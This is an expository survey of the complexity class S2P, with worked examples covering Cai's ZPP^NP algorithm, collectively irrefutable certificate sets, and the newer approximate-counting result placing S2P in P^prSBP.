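Hirsch and Volkovich strengthened the result for MA by taking the coins from a pseudorandom list of polynomially many strings, which their algorithm first finds with an L2P oracle. Any circuit up to a chosen size accepts nearly the same fraction of this list as of all strings. An MA question then becomes the NP question of whether some proof passes the check on every string in the list. This NP question has a definite answer even when the input breaks the promise of the original MA problem, which avoids the difficulty that prS2P oracles cause. So L2P, and therefore S2P, contains every problem that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an oracle for promise-MA.

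### Three ways to prove it

Canetti, and also Russell and Sundaram, adapted Lautemann's proof that BPP is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy to show that BPP is in S2P. Russell and Sundaram also covered MA by proving a more general theorem about one-round protocols whose verifier tosses coins. It states that a problem is in S2P if the prover who is right always has a certificate that wins with high probability against any message from the other prover. BPP is the special case in which the verifier ignores both provers, and MA is the case in which it ignores only the no-prover. If the acceptance probability is unrestricted, the contest becomes a zero-sum game.

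The proof first reduces the error to 2^−(q+n), where q is the length of the messages and n the length of the input. By a union bound over the opponent's 2^q messages, an honest certificate then beats all of them on all but a fraction 2^−n of the coin sequences. A shifting argument then removes the randomness. With r coins, the yes-prover adds r strings to its message and the no-prover adds r². The no-prover's list does not grow with the length of the yes-prover's proof, because the lower error already covers every possible proof, but reducing the error requires more coins.

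Goldreich and Zuckerman's own proof for BPP replaces the shifts with Zuckerman's much stronger method of reducing errors, which turns any BPP algorithm into one that uses m coins and errs on fewer than 2^(m/3) of the 2^m sequences. They used it to put BPP in MA, but it also gives a simple one-exchange protocol in which the yes-prover writes the first half of the coin sequence and the no-prover writes the second half. If m is 120, each prover has 2^60 possible halves to choose from, but fewer than 2^40 full sequences give the wrong answer. Each prover therefore has a half that gives the right answer whatever the other writes, and the honest prover can use it as an irrefutable certificate.

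Volkovich's proof works with an error of 1/4, without repetition. It sorts the coin sequences into buckets with a random hash function drawn from a k-wise independent family, so the function's values on any k different inputs are independent and uniformly random. For 100 coins, k is 128 and there are 2^84 buckets, averaging 65,536 sequences each. On a yes-instance, at least three quarters of all sequences are accepting, so under any hash function some bucket contains at least 49,152 of them. On a no-instance, a bucket contains at most 16,384 accepting sequences on average, and the probability that at least one bucket contains 32,768 or more is at most 2^−281. The verifier sends the hash function, and the prover replies with 32,768 accepting sequences from one bucket.

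The prover has to see the hash function before choosing a bucket, so the two messages cannot be simultaneous and this does not give a new proof that BPP lies in S2P. Oded Goldreich, commenting on Volkovich's paper, called the proof simpler and more intuitive than earlier ones but noted that it places BPP in a version of AM, whereas Lautemann's proof places it in the corresponding version of MA. Volkovich also uses the hashing to put BPP and MA in ZPP^NP, which already follows from Cai's theorem.

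### Why the argument stops short of AM

In AM (Arthur–Merlin), the verifier tosses its coins first and shows them to the prover, who then sends a proof. The protocol can be designed so that on a yes-instance every coin sequence has a proof that passes, while on a no-instance most sequences have none. AM contains MA, and nobody knows whether AM lies in S2P.

Shifting fails for AM because the proof may depend on the coins. The verifier's coins would be σ ⊕ τ, and the yes-prover would have to attach a proof for σ ⊕ τ without knowing τ. Covering every possible τ would take exponentially many proofs. If the no-prover commits to a coin sequence first, the yes-prover can respond with a proof for it, which is why AM lies in Π2P. Goldreich and Zuckerman list as a challenge showing that AM also lies in Σ2P, and a proof that S2P contains AM would meet it.

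Hirsch and Volkovich list as open whether S2P contains even a smaller class, SBP. *Error-bounded probabilistic computations between MA and AM* (Böhler, Glaßer and Meister, 2002) introduced SBP, which relaxes BPP by letting the acceptance probabilities be exponentially small as long as a constant factor separates yes from no. With 100 coins, an SBP algorithm might accept on at least 2^51 sequences for a yes-instance and at most 2^50 for a no-instance. One hundred yes-strings would then hit only a tiny fraction of the 2^100 no-strings in either case. Repeating the algorithm widens the ratio between the two acceptance probabilities but makes both even smaller.

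The blog Computational Complexity (2003) reports an oracle relative to which SBP is not in Σ2P. Relative to that oracle, S2P contains neither SBP nor AM. The shifting argument works with any oracle, so no refinement of it that keeps this property can show that either class is in S2P.

Most of the evidence nevertheless suggests that AM is contained in S2P. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) recalls that AM equals NP if certain problems require large circuits, which would put AM in S2P because NP is. In the other direction, *Finding Irrefutable Certificates for S₂ᵖ via Arthur and Merlin* (Chakaravarthy and Roy, 2008) proves unconditionally that a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for promise-AM can solve every problem in S2P.

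## Finding the winner without the provers

Every protocol so far relies on an all-powerful prover to find an irrefutable certificate. Without the provers, we have an enormous table and the verifier's rule for filling in any single cell. To decide whether x is a yes-instance, we must find out whether the table has a column of 1s or a row of 0s. Cai proved that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can do this without ever giving a wrong answer, so S2P lies in ZPP^NP.

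### Why single counterexamples are too slow

An algorithm with an NP oracle can test whether a yes-certificate y is irrefutable, because "does some z beat y?" is an NP question. It can also find such a z one bit at a time, just as the algorithm for the largest satisfying assignment fixed its variables. A simple loop alternates between finding a no-certificate that beats every yes-certificate found so far and finding a yes-certificate that beats every no-certificate found so far. It stops when no such certificate exists. The loop always ends with the right answer, but it may take exponentially long.

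Suppose certificates are 64-bit numbers and y beats z when y is at least as large as z. The largest number is then an irrefutable yes-certificate. If the loop starts with y = 0 and the oracle always finds the smallest number that beats the current one, the next certificates are z = 1, y = 1, z = 2, y = 2 and so on, and the loop runs for about 2^64 rounds.

Cai's algorithm replaces the single counterexample with a random sample of the counterexamples. If the sample is 128 random numbers above 0, the smallest y that beats them all is the largest of them, and on average it leaves fewer than 1% of the no-certificates unbeaten. Seven or eight such rounds reduce 2^64 candidates to a few thousand.

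### The algorithm

Cai pads the certificates so that both provers' messages have the same length n, a power of 2. The algorithm keeps a list L of yes-certificates, which starts with a single arbitrary string, such as n zeros. A survivor is a no-certificate that beats every certificate on L. Each stage has four steps:

1. Ask the oracle whether there is a survivor. If there is none, accept, meaning that x is a yes-instance.
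2. Otherwise collect survivors one at a time until there are no more or until the count passes n². If there are at most n², ask for each of them whether some yes-certificate beats it. If one of them is unbeatable, reject. If every one of them loses to something, accept.
3. If there are more than n² survivors, draw a random sample S from them.
4. Ask whether some yes-certificate beats every string in S. If none does, reject. If one does, find it, add it to L and begin the next stage.

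If the sampling fails, or if the algorithm has gone through n stages without deciding, it stops and gives no answer.

All the questions are NP questions because L, S and the collected survivors have polynomial length. For example, checking that a string z is a survivor takes only one run of the verifier for each certificate on L.

### A small table by hand

Here is a yes-instance with five yes-certificates and eight no-certificates. Because the table is so small, the cut-off in step 2 is two survivors instead of n², and each sample contains three strings.

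| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | y5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The list starts as {y1}. y1 beats only z1 and z2, so the other six no-certificates survive, which is more than two. Suppose the sample is z3, z5 and z8. The first yes-certificate that beats all three is y3, so the list becomes {y1, y3}. Only z6 and z7 survive. The oracle reports that some yes-certificate beats z6 (y2 does) and that some yes-certificate beats z7 (y4 does), so the algorithm accepts.

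An unlucky sample would have slowed the algorithm down without changing its final answer. If all three draws had been z7, the first yes-certificate to beat the sample would have been y4, which beats only two of the six survivors. Four would have remained, and the algorithm would have needed another stage.

Changing the two 1s in row z7 to 0s makes the table a no-instance. With the sample z3, z5 and z8, the algorithm again adds y3 and is left with z6 and z7, but now no yes-certificate beats z7, so it rejects in step 2. If z7 had been in the sample, no yes-certificate would have beaten the whole sample, and the algorithm would have rejected in step 4.

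### Why it never errs

The algorithm never accepts a no-instance. On such an instance, the no-prover has an irrefutable certificate z₀, which beats every yes-certificate, including those on L, so z₀ is always a survivor. The algorithm therefore cannot accept in step 1, which requires that there be no survivors. It cannot accept in step 2 either, because z₀ would be on the complete list of survivors and the oracle would report that nothing beats it.

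A rejection in step 2 is correct because the algorithm has found a no-certificate that beats every yes-certificate. A rejection in step 4 is correct because if x were a yes-instance, some y₀ would beat every no-certificate, including every string in S, and the oracle would have reported that such a certificate exists.

None of these arguments uses probability. They hold even if an adversary chooses the sample, because x is not a yes-instance whenever no single yes-certificate beats every no-certificate in the sample. The random choices affect only how many stages the algorithm needs.

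The arguments need one of the provers to have an irrefutable certificate. Fortnow and colleagues point out that Cai's proof therefore also covers promise problems in prS2P. On an input that breaks the promise, the algorithm still runs, but its answer is meaningless. For example, if y beats z only when they are equal, neither prover has an irrefutable certificate. The algorithm still rejects, because no yes-certificate beats two different strings in the sample.

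### Why the survivors halve

The oracle may return any yes-certificate that beats the sample. We call a yes-certificate bad if it beats fewer than half of the current survivors. The proof shows that, with high probability, no bad certificate beats the whole sample, so any certificate the oracle returns removes at least half of the survivors.

Suppose first that we could draw survivors uniformly at random. Take certificates of 64 bits and a sample of 128 independent draws. A fixed bad certificate beats each draw with probability below 1/2, so it beats all 128 with probability below 2^−128. There are at most 2^64 bad certificates. By the union bound, the probability that any of them beats the whole sample is below

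2^64 × 2^−128 = 2^−64.

In the small table, y2 and y4 each beat two of the six survivors of the first stage, so each beats all three random draws with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. y1 beats no survivors. A sample of three therefore lets a bad certificate through with probability 2/27, or about 7%.

The algorithm uses randomness to choose a sample that is hard to beat, and the NP oracle can search all the yes-certificates for one that beats it. Choosing a yes-certificate at random instead would not work, because a yes-instance may have just one good certificate among 2^64, and a random one may lose to almost every no-certificate.

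With certificates of n = 64 bits, there are at most 2^64 survivors at the start, about 1.8 × 10^19. After 52 halvings, at most 2^12 = 4,096 = n² remain, so the algorithm reaches step 2 with at most 53 certificates on its list. The probability that any of the 52 stages fails to halve the survivors is below 52 × 2^−64, or about 3 × 10^−18. Each survivor takes 65 queries to collect, one to learn that it exists and 64 to find its bits, so collecting 4,096 takes about 266,000 queries. Testing them takes another 4,096. For general n, the number of halvings is at most n − 2 log₂ n.

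On a no-instance, the algorithm runs the same stages, but z₀ survives all of them. The algorithm either rejects early, because it finds a sample that no yes-certificate beats, or finds z₀ among the last few thousand survivors.

### Drawing the sample

An NP oracle can determine whether a survivor exists, but it does not directly provide a random one. The alphabetically first survivors are easy to find but unsuitable as a sample, because some bad certificate might beat all of them. Cai's sampling lemma instead uses random hash functions to draw the sample. The sample is somewhat skewed, but the probability that it misses any fixed set containing more than half of the survivors is at most 2^(−2n), which is small enough for the union bound.

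The sampler first needs a rough estimate of N, the number of survivors. Cai draws a hash function, which maps n-bit strings to k-bit values, from a family in which the values of any two different strings are independent and uniformly random. For instance, one can treat a string z as an element of the field with 2^n elements, compute az + b for random a and b, and keep k bits of the result. A function isolates a survivor if no other survivor has the same value.

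The sampler draws 4n functions for each k and looks for the smallest k at which every survivor is isolated by at least one function. To check a given k, it asks the NP oracle whether some survivor z is isolated by none of them, meaning that for each function, another survivor collides with z. The evidence for a "yes" is z and the 4n colliding survivors. For 64-bit certificates, that is 257 strings, or about two kilobytes.

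The smallest such k says a lot about N:

- If N is at most 2^(k−1), each function fails to isolate a given survivor with probability at most 1/2. All 4n functions fail on it with probability at most 2^(−4n), which is small enough to cover every survivor at once.
- If N is more than 4n × 2^k, isolating every survivor is impossible, because one function can isolate at most one survivor for each of its 2^k values.

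So if k₀ is the smallest k that works, U = 4n × 2^k₀ is certainly at least N, and with overwhelming probability it is less than 16n times N. For n = 64, that upper bound is 1,024 times N.

The sampler now draws a fresh hash function that maps each survivor to one of nU/2 cells. On average, at most N/n pairs of survivors share a cell. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least N/8 pairs do so is at most 8/n, which is 1/8 when n is 64. Otherwise, at most N/4 survivors share a cell, so at least 3N/4 have one to themselves.

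The sampler picks a random cell and asks the oracle whether it contains a survivor. If it does, the sampler finds a survivor bit by bit and adds it to the sample. Otherwise, it tries another cell. Most cells are empty. For n = 64 and a good hash function, the chance of picking an occupied cell is at least 3/(32n²), or about 1 in 43,700. Cai allows 20n³ tries, or about 5.2 million.

This procedure favours survivors that have a cell to themselves. But let T be a set of more than half of the survivors, such as those that a particular bad certificate fails to beat. At least N/4 members of T have their own cells, and at most N cells are occupied, so an occupied cell yields a member of T with probability at least 1/4. The sampler has no way to check whether a hash function is good, so in each of 5n rounds it draws n functions and tries to get one string from each. For n = 64, the probability that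 all 320 rounds miss T is at most about (3/4)^320, or 10^−40. The lemma requires 2^−128, which is about 3 × 10^−39. If a whole round yields no string, the sampler stops and the algorithm gives no answer, but this is far less likely still.

In the worst case the sampler queries 100n^5 cells in a stage, which is polynomial but comes to over a hundred billion for 64-bit certificates. Mihir Bellare, Goldreich and Erez Petrank had shown how to draw exactly uniform samples with an NP oracle, and with their method 128 strings would be enough. Cai mentions their work but preferred a short self-contained proof. Fortnow and colleagues use the uniform sampler in a second proof of the theorem, which estimates the value of a game by playing it repeatedly.

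### An answer without a certificate

In the small table, the algorithm accepted with y1, which loses to six no-certificates, and y3, which loses to three. It did so without ever obtaining y5, the only irrefutable certificate. Its accepting runs show that a small set of yes-certificates is collectively irrefutable, meaning that every no-certificate loses to at least one of them. In the example, this set is y1, y2, y3 and y4, where y2 and y4 beat the two no-certificates that y1 and y3 do not.

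Such a set can be much easier to find than a single irrefutable certificate. Take one of Korten and Pitassi's functions f from the nonzero 64-bit strings to the 64-bit strings, given as a circuit. Let the yes-prover name a string w and the no-prover an input u, and let the yes-prover win if f(u) is not w. The irrefutable certificates are exactly the strings that f misses, and f always misses at least one, so every such f gives a yes-instance. But any two different strings are collectively irrefutable, because f cannot map one input to both. Cai's algorithm therefore accepts almost immediately, with a list that may contain two strings that f hits. Finding a string that f misses may still be infeasible, as Korten and Pitassi showed in the decision-tree model.

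Fortnow (2025), in *Search versus Decision for S_2^P*, proved that finding irrefutable certificates is as hard as any problem in TFNP^NP. This class consists of the search problems in which every input has a polynomial-length solution that a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can check. Finding an irrefutable certificate is itself in this class, since one always exists and can be checked with a single NP query.

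For the other direction, take any problem in TFNP^NP and build a contest from its checking algorithm. The yes-prover sends a proposed solution and a record of the check, in the format used for P^NP problems. The no-prover sends the number of one query and an assignment. The yes-prover wins if the record ends in acceptance, all its assignments are valid, and the no-prover's assignment does not show that a "no" answer is false. An honest record for a correct solution beats every no-prover message. Conversely, if a record beats every such message, its "yes" answers have valid assignments and its "no" answers are true, since some assignment would otherwise refute one, so the proposed solution is correct. Because a solution always exists, the yes-prover can always win. The decision problem therefore has the answer yes on every input, and the only difficulty is finding a winning message.

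Fortnow shows that if a polynomial-time algorithm could find irrefutable certificates by asking S2P decision questions, all of Σ2P ∩ Π2P would lie in ZPP^NP. For a problem in the intersection, finding evidence for one answer or the other is a TFNP^NP problem, so the assumed algorithm and Cai's algorithm would together find it. Most of the evidence is against such a collapse, and so against a general search algorithm.

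Cai's theorem can still produce strings when a one-exchange protocol singles out one string as its output. Each bit of that string is an S2P question, so running Cai's algorithm once per bit recovers the string. *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size* (2023) applies the theorem to circuits that map n bits to n + 1 bits. Such a circuit never outputs at least half of the (n + 1)-bit strings. Guessing strings at random and checking each with one NP query finds a missed string, but different runs may find different ones. The algorithm from Cai's theorem outputs the same missed string in every run that gives an answer. The paper's corollaries include constructions of Ramsey graphs and of truth tables that no small circuit computes.

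### Results that the theorem absorbed

Four years before Cai's proof, Goldreich and Zuckerman and, independently, Arvind and Köbler showed that MA lies in ZPP^NP. Russell and Sundaram had already placed MA in S2P, so Cai's theorem implies this result.

The direct proof by Goldreich and Zuckerman uses what later became step 4 of Cai's algorithm, with an empty list and with coin sequences as the no-certificates. Suppose proofs have 1,000 bits and a valid proof passes the check on every coin sequence. Their algorithm draws 2,000 random sequences and uses the oracle to look for a proof that passes on all of them. If there is none, it rejects, and this is always correct. The probability that some proof with a pass rate below 2/3 passes on all 2,000 sequences is at most 2^1,000 × (2/3)^2,000, which is less than 10^−51.

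The two proofs differ in how they confirm the certificate that the oracle returns. Goldreich and Zuckerman apply Zuckerman's error reduction to the check, pick the first half of a coin sequence at random, and ask whether the certificate passes with every possible second half. They accept if it does and give no answer otherwise. Whatever the first half is, a false certificate fails with at least one second half, so they never accept a false one. In Cai's proof, the oracle looks for survivors directly, and any it finds go into the next sample.

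Volkovich gives a shorter direct proof with the same bucket hashing as in the proof for BPP. The algorithm rejects if no proof has a bucket with enough accepting sequences. Otherwise it finds such a proof and accepts if no bucket has that many sequences on which the proof fails. The argument as written overlooks that a yes-instance may have, besides its good proofs, one that passes on exactly half of the coin sequences. If the oracle returns that one, some bucket always contains enough failing sequences, and the algorithm never answers. Repeating the check and requiring a higher pass rate in the first question than in the second fixes this.

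### Removing the coins, and the converse

If a deterministic algorithm could replace Cai's, S2P would equal P^NP. Fortnow and colleagues explain that this is hard to prove because a proof would also show that EXP^NP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle, does not have small circuits. They would regard that result as major progress on lower bounds. If EXP^NP had small circuits, known theorems would give EXP^NP = EXP = MA, where EXP is ordinary exponential time. If S2P also equaled P^NP, all of EXP^NP would be in P^NP, since MA lies in S2P. This is impossible because exponential time with an oracle can solve more problems than polynomial time with the same oracle.

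Nobody knows whether S2P contains ZPP^NP. *On zero error algorithms having oracle access to one query* proves that it contains every problem solvable by a zero-error algorithm that makes at most one NP query on each run. Such algorithms can solve every problem in BPP, so proving that P^NP contains all the problems they solve would also prove that it contains BPP, which is an open problem. Cai's algorithm makes many queries, and each depends on earlier answers. Hirsch and Volkovich have since shown that a deterministic algorithm can decide every problem in S2P if its oracle does approximate counting instead of answering NP questions. They do not know whether such an algorithm can also solve everything in ZPP^NP.

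## Producing certificates by approximate counting

Cai's algorithm never gives a wrong verdict, but someone who did not see it run may want evidence. For a problem in S2P, the evidence could be one irrefutable certificate or a collectively irrefutable set, which is a set of certificates that no single opposing certificate beats in every case.

### One certificate or several

One NP query can check whether some no-certificate beats every member of a set of yes-certificates, just as one query can check a single certificate. If none does, the input is a yes-instance, because on a no-instance the no-prover has an irrefutable certificate, which would beat the whole set. This inference holds only if the table is valid. In matching pennies, where the table is not valid, each prover's two messages form a collectively irrefutable set, so neither set shows that its prover is right.

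Finding a single irrefutable certificate seems too hard for a ZPP^NP algorithm. Chakaravarthy and Roy considered tables that are given as circuits and promised to have a column of 1s or a row of 0s. If a ZPP^NP algorithm could find an irrefutable certificate in every such table, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to BPP^NP, the class of problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can solve with a small probability of error.

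A Σ2P question asks whether there is a y such that a quick check succeeds for all z. The results of the check form a table with a column for each y and a row for each z. If the answer is yes, the table has a column of 1s, and the assumed algorithm finds one with probability at least 1/2. If the answer is no, there is no such column, so whatever the algorithm returns fails the one-question test. Σ2P would then lie in BPP^NP, and so would the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Fortnow's hardness result for the same search, which involves the class TFNP^NP, has a weaker consequence because it concerns protocols that are valid on every input.

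Collectively irrefutable sets are easier to find than single irrefutable certificates. When Cai's algorithm accepts, its run shows that such a set exists for the yes-prover, with at most 53 + 4,096 = 4,149 members for 64-bit certificates. If it rejects because no yes-certificate beats its whole sample, the sample is such a set for the no-prover. Later deterministic algorithms produce smaller sets.

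### Every table has a small set on one side

In 1999 Goldreich and Wigderson proved that at least one prover always has a small collectively irrefutable set of certificates. If each prover has 2^64 possible certificates, for example, at least one of them has such a set of at most 65. The lemma holds for every table of 0s and 1s, whether or not it comes from a valid protocol. *Simplified Derandomization of BPP Using a Hitting Set Generator* is the final version of that work, by Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, and it proves the lemma with a greedy procedure.

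The procedure picks a yes-certificate that beats at least half of the no-certificates, then one that beats at least half of those left over, and so on. If it never gets stuck, at most one no-certificate is left after 64 picks and none after 65.

Suppose instead that it gets stuck, and let S be the set of no-certificates left at that point. Every yes-certificate beats fewer than half of S, so it loses to more than half of S. A member of S therefore beats more than half of all yes-certificates on average, so at least one member beats more than half of them. The same reasoning applies to the yes-certificates that this member does not beat, so 64 members of S are enough to beat every yes-certificate.

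Suppose each side has four certificates and the yes-prover wins only when the two numbers match. Each yes-certificate beats only one of the four no-certificates, so the procedure gets stuck at once and S contains all four. The certificate z1 beats y2, y3 and y4, and z2 beats y1, so the set {z1, z2} is collectively irrefutable.

Chakaravarthy and Roy quote the lemma with 64 members, but a bound equal to the number of bits is too small by one, which is why there is a 65th. In matching pennies, for example, certificates have one bit, and neither player has a single irrefutable certificate.

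Goldreich and colleagues used the lemma to remove randomness from BPP algorithms. They assumed a generator that outputs a short list of coin sequences meeting every large set that a small circuit can recognize. They ran the BPP algorithm on the bitwise sum of every pair from the list and wrote the answers in a table. The lemma shows how to read the correct answer from this table, which is small enough for the greedy procedure to examine every cell. Examining every cell is infeasible when a table has 2^64 columns, so the algorithm has to find a good certificate at each round in some other way.

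### Looking for the best certificate

Chakaravarthy and Roy build the good certificate one bit at a time. Suppose the table has an irrefutable yes-certificate. We could fix the first bit by asking an oracle whether some certificate beginning with 0 beats at least half of the remaining no-certificates, then continue with the next bit. But answering this question requires exact counting, which is believed to be much harder than anything in S2P.

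The search therefore allows a small loss at each bit. The oracle only has to distinguish prefixes that extend to a certificate beating a fraction ρ of the remaining no-certificates from prefixes whose extensions all beat at most ρ − ε. For prefixes in between, it may give either answer. With 64-bit certificates, ε is 1/4,096. The search starts from ρ = 1, because an irrefutable certificate exists, and loses at most 1/64 over the 64 bits, so the certificate it finds beats at least 63/64 of the remaining no-certificates.

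A promise-AM oracle can make this distinction. The steps are as follows:

1. Replace single no-certificates by long lists of them, and count a list as beaten if the yes-certificate beats more than a fraction ρ − ε/2 of its entries. This turns the small gap into a large one. With the numbers above, each list has 2^34 entries, or about 17 billion.
2. The prover names a yes-certificate y with the given prefix and claims that it beats very many lists.
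3. The verifier sends k random hash functions with k-bit values.
4. The prover must show a beaten list that collides with another beaten list under every one of the functions.

Cai's sampler estimates the number of survivors with the same kind of test. If y beats more than k × 2^k lists, then for any choice of the k hash functions, some list among them collides, under each function, with one of the others. If y beats at most 2^(k−1) lists, such a list exists with probability at most 1/2. The protocol has three messages, but a standard result converts any such protocol into a two-message AM protocol.

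Since the algorithm does not know which prover is right, it runs the search once for each side. One search may return a set that is not collectively irrefutable, so the algorithm uses an NP query to identify the set that is. Chakaravarthy and Roy bound the size of this set by 64 for 64-bit certificates. By their own numbers, 11 members are enough, because each round leaves at most 1/64 of the opposing certificates and 64^11 = 2^66 is more than 2^64. For tables that may have no irrefutable certificate, their bound is 64², or 4,096.

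The algorithm is deterministic apart from its oracle, so S2P lies in P^prAM, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an oracle for promise problems in AM.

### Following averages instead

In November 2026, Hirsch and Volkovich replaced the AM oracle with approximate counting. Asking whether some certificate with a given prefix beats many others combines a search with a count. They need only counts, because they ask instead how many opposing certificates an average certificate with that prefix beats.

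Approximate counting is equivalent to an oracle for prSBP, the promise version of SBP. The standard prSBP problem is to decide whether at least m or at most m/2 inputs satisfy a given circuit, with a promise that one of these is true. Copying the circuit makes this coarse test more precise. If N inputs satisfy a circuit, then N^k tuples of inputs satisfy k separate copies of it, so an estimate of N^k within a factor of 4 gives an estimate of N within a factor of the k-th root of 4. For k = 1,536, that factor is less than 1.001. With m = 1, the oracle decides exactly whether N is 0, so it can also answer SAT questions.

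The promise-AM oracle can estimate the sizes of more sets, including those whose members need a witness to prove membership. Böhler, Glaßer and Meister built an oracle relative to which SBP and AM differ. This suggests that prSBP is a real improvement.

The algorithm keeps a list R of yes-certificates and a list T of no-certificates, both empty at first. The remaining table contains the yes-certificates that no member of T beats and the no-certificates that no member of R beats. Each round has three steps:

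1. If no no-certificates remain, output R. If no yes-certificates remain, output T.
2. Estimate the number of 1s and the number of 0s in the remaining table, each to within a factor of 2, and see which estimate is larger.
3. If it is the estimate for the 1s, find a yes-certificate that beats more than a quarter of the remaining no-certificates and add it to R. Otherwise, find a no-certificate that beats more than a quarter of the remaining yes-certificates and add it to T.

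The second step makes the third step possible. Each estimate is at least the true number and at most twice that number. So if the 1s have the larger estimate, there are at most twice as many 0s as 1s, and at least a third of the cells contain a 1. On average, a yes-certificate then beats at least a third of the remaining no-certificates.

To find a yes-certificate that is nearly as good as the average, the algorithm splits the remaining yes-certificates by their first bit. At least one half has an average as high as before the split. Each half's average is the number of 1s in its columns divided by the number of its columns, so the algorithm can estimate it with two counts. It keeps the half with the higher estimate, splits that half by the second bit, and continues until one certificate is left.

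Wrong choices are possible when the two averages are close, but they lower the average only slightly. For 64-bit certificates, every count is accurate to within 1/512, so each bit reduces the average by a factor of at most (513/512)². Over 64 bits, the total reduction is at most a factor of about 1.28, which is less than 4/3. A third divided by 4/3 is a quarter, so the chosen certificate beats more than a quarter of the remaining no-certificates.

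Here is a yes-instance with two-bit certificates:

| | y00 | y01 | y10 | y11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z00 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| z10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| z11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

We can use exact counts for such a small table. It has ten 1s and six 0s, so the algorithm looks for a yes-certificate. The two yes-certificates that begin with 0 beat three no-certificates on average. Of the two that begin with 1, one beats four and the other beats none, an average of two. The algorithm therefore chooses 0 as the first bit. y00 and y01 are equally good, and it takes y00, which beats every no-certificate except z11. The row for z11 has two 1s and two 0s. If the algorithm breaks ties in favour of 1s and of smaller certificates, it adds y01 next. Every no-certificate loses to y00 or y01, so the algorithm outputs these two.

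The list omits y10, the only irrefutable certificate, because y11 lowers the average of the half that contains them both. A search that compared the best certificate with each prefix would have found y10 directly.

Each round removes more than a quarter of the remaining table. With 64-bit certificates on both sides, the table starts with 2^128 cells, and after 309 rounds less than one cell would be left. Hirsch and Volkovich give a simpler bound of 3(a + b) + 1 rounds for certificates of a and b bits, which is 385 here. Each round needs at most 258 counts, four for each bit and two to compare the 1s with the 0s, so the 309 rounds take at most about 80,000 counts.

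If the yes-prover has an irrefutable certificate, no member of T beats it, so it remains in the table until the end and the algorithm can only output R. For the same reason, on a no-instance the algorithm can only output T. Whether the algorithm outputs R or T therefore determines the answer.

The lemma covers every table, so the algorithm returns a set even for tables that break the promise. It can therefore replace a prS2P oracle. Whenever a polynomial-time algorithm queries the oracle, we can run the search on that query's table and answer "yes" if the set comes from the yes-side. This answer is correct whenever the query satisfies the promise, and otherwise any answer is allowed. Hence P^prS2P lies in P^prSBP, which implies the weaker statement that S2P does too.

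Hirsch and Volkovich report that they discussed the proofs with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked GPT-6 Astra to verify the results, and had Claude Opus 5.5 draft the text. They checked the content themselves.

### When a set contains the single certificate

For problems in L2P, the collectively irrefutable set found by approximate counting yields an irrefutable certificate. Suppose each prover names an element of a linear order, and the smaller element wins, with ties going to the yes-prover. The smallest element is then an irrefutable yes-certificate. As a no-certificate, it loses only to itself, so every collectively irrefutable set of yes-certificates must contain it. Comparing the members of the set then identifies the smallest element.

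An earlier algorithm by Hirsch and Volkovich finds the smallest element more directly. It starts with any element and takes the set of all elements up to and including it. An element's rank is the number of elements below it, so the average rank in this set is half the starting element's rank. The algorithm then fixes one bit at a time, each time keeping the part of the set with the lower average rank, until it reaches a single element with roughly half the original rank. For 64-bit strings, a little more than 64 repetitions are enough to find the smallest element. The new algorithm applies the same bit-by-bit search to tables that have no such order.

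### Two upper bounds side by side

S2P is now known to lie in both ZPP^NP and P^prSBP, but neither class is known to contain the other. ZPP^NP algorithms are randomized and get exact answers to NP questions, while P^prSBP algorithms are deterministic and use an oracle for approximate counting.

A randomized algorithm with an NP oracle can also estimate counts by hashing, but its estimates are occasionally wrong, and the errors cannot always be detected. Chakaravarthy and Roy used such a simulation to show that P^prAM, and therefore P^prSBP, lies in BPP^NP. When the goal is to find a collectively irrefutable set, these errors never lead to a wrong output, because one NP query checks the finished set and the algorithm can output nothing if the check fails. They recovered Cai's theorem from their algorithm this way. For other problems in P^prSBP, the computation may output only a yes or no that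 no NP query can check.

An oracle argument suggests that this obstacle is serious. ZPP^NP lies in Σ2P relative to every oracle, so it does not contain P^prSBP relative to the oracle for which SBP is not in Σ2P.

In the other direction, Chakaravarthy and Roy proved a partial result in *Arthur and Merlin as Oracles*. They showed that the larger class P^prAM contains every problem that a randomized algorithm can solve with an NP oracle and small error probability, provided that the algorithm makes all its oracle queries at once.

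In the algorithm above, each approximate count depends on the results of earlier ones. If all the counts could be made at once, S2P would lie in a class called BPP_path, and P^NP would lie in PP, the class of problems that a randomized algorithm answers correctly with probability above 1/2, however slightly. Richard Beigel built an oracle relative to which P^NP is not in PP, so no proof that works with all oracles can remove this dependence.

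### When S2P equals P^NP

P^NP lies in S2P, and S2P lies in P^NP if certain problems require large circuits. Shaltiel and Umans (2006), in *Pseudorandomness for Approximate Counting and Sampling*, proved the second containment by removing the randomness from Cai's algorithm. The algorithm uses randomness only to sample survivors, so it would work equally well with a fixed list of survivors on which every small circuit outputs 1 about as often as it does on all survivors. For a given yes-certificate y, a small circuit can check whether y beats z, so a certificate that beats fewer than half of the survivors would beat at most about half of the list, and could not beat all of it.

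Shaltiel and Umans construct such lists under a hardness assumption no stronger than the one researchers use to prove AM = NP. It concerns single-valued nondeterministic circuits, which take a helper string along with the input. For every input, at least one helper string makes the circuit output the correct answer, and every other string produces either the correct answer or an output meaning "no answer". The assumption is that some problem solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle needs circuits of this kind with size at least 2^(δn), for some constant δ > 0 and all large n. They show that this implies hardness even against circuits that can make many NP queries in parallel, which is the hardness their construction uses.

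Chakaravarthy and Roy obtained the same equality from their own algorithm, under the version of the assumption that Miltersen and Vinodchandran used for AM. That version provides a polynomial-size list of coin sequences that can replace the random ones in an AM protocol. A promise-AM query then becomes the NP question of whether every sequence on the list has a proof that the verifier accepts.

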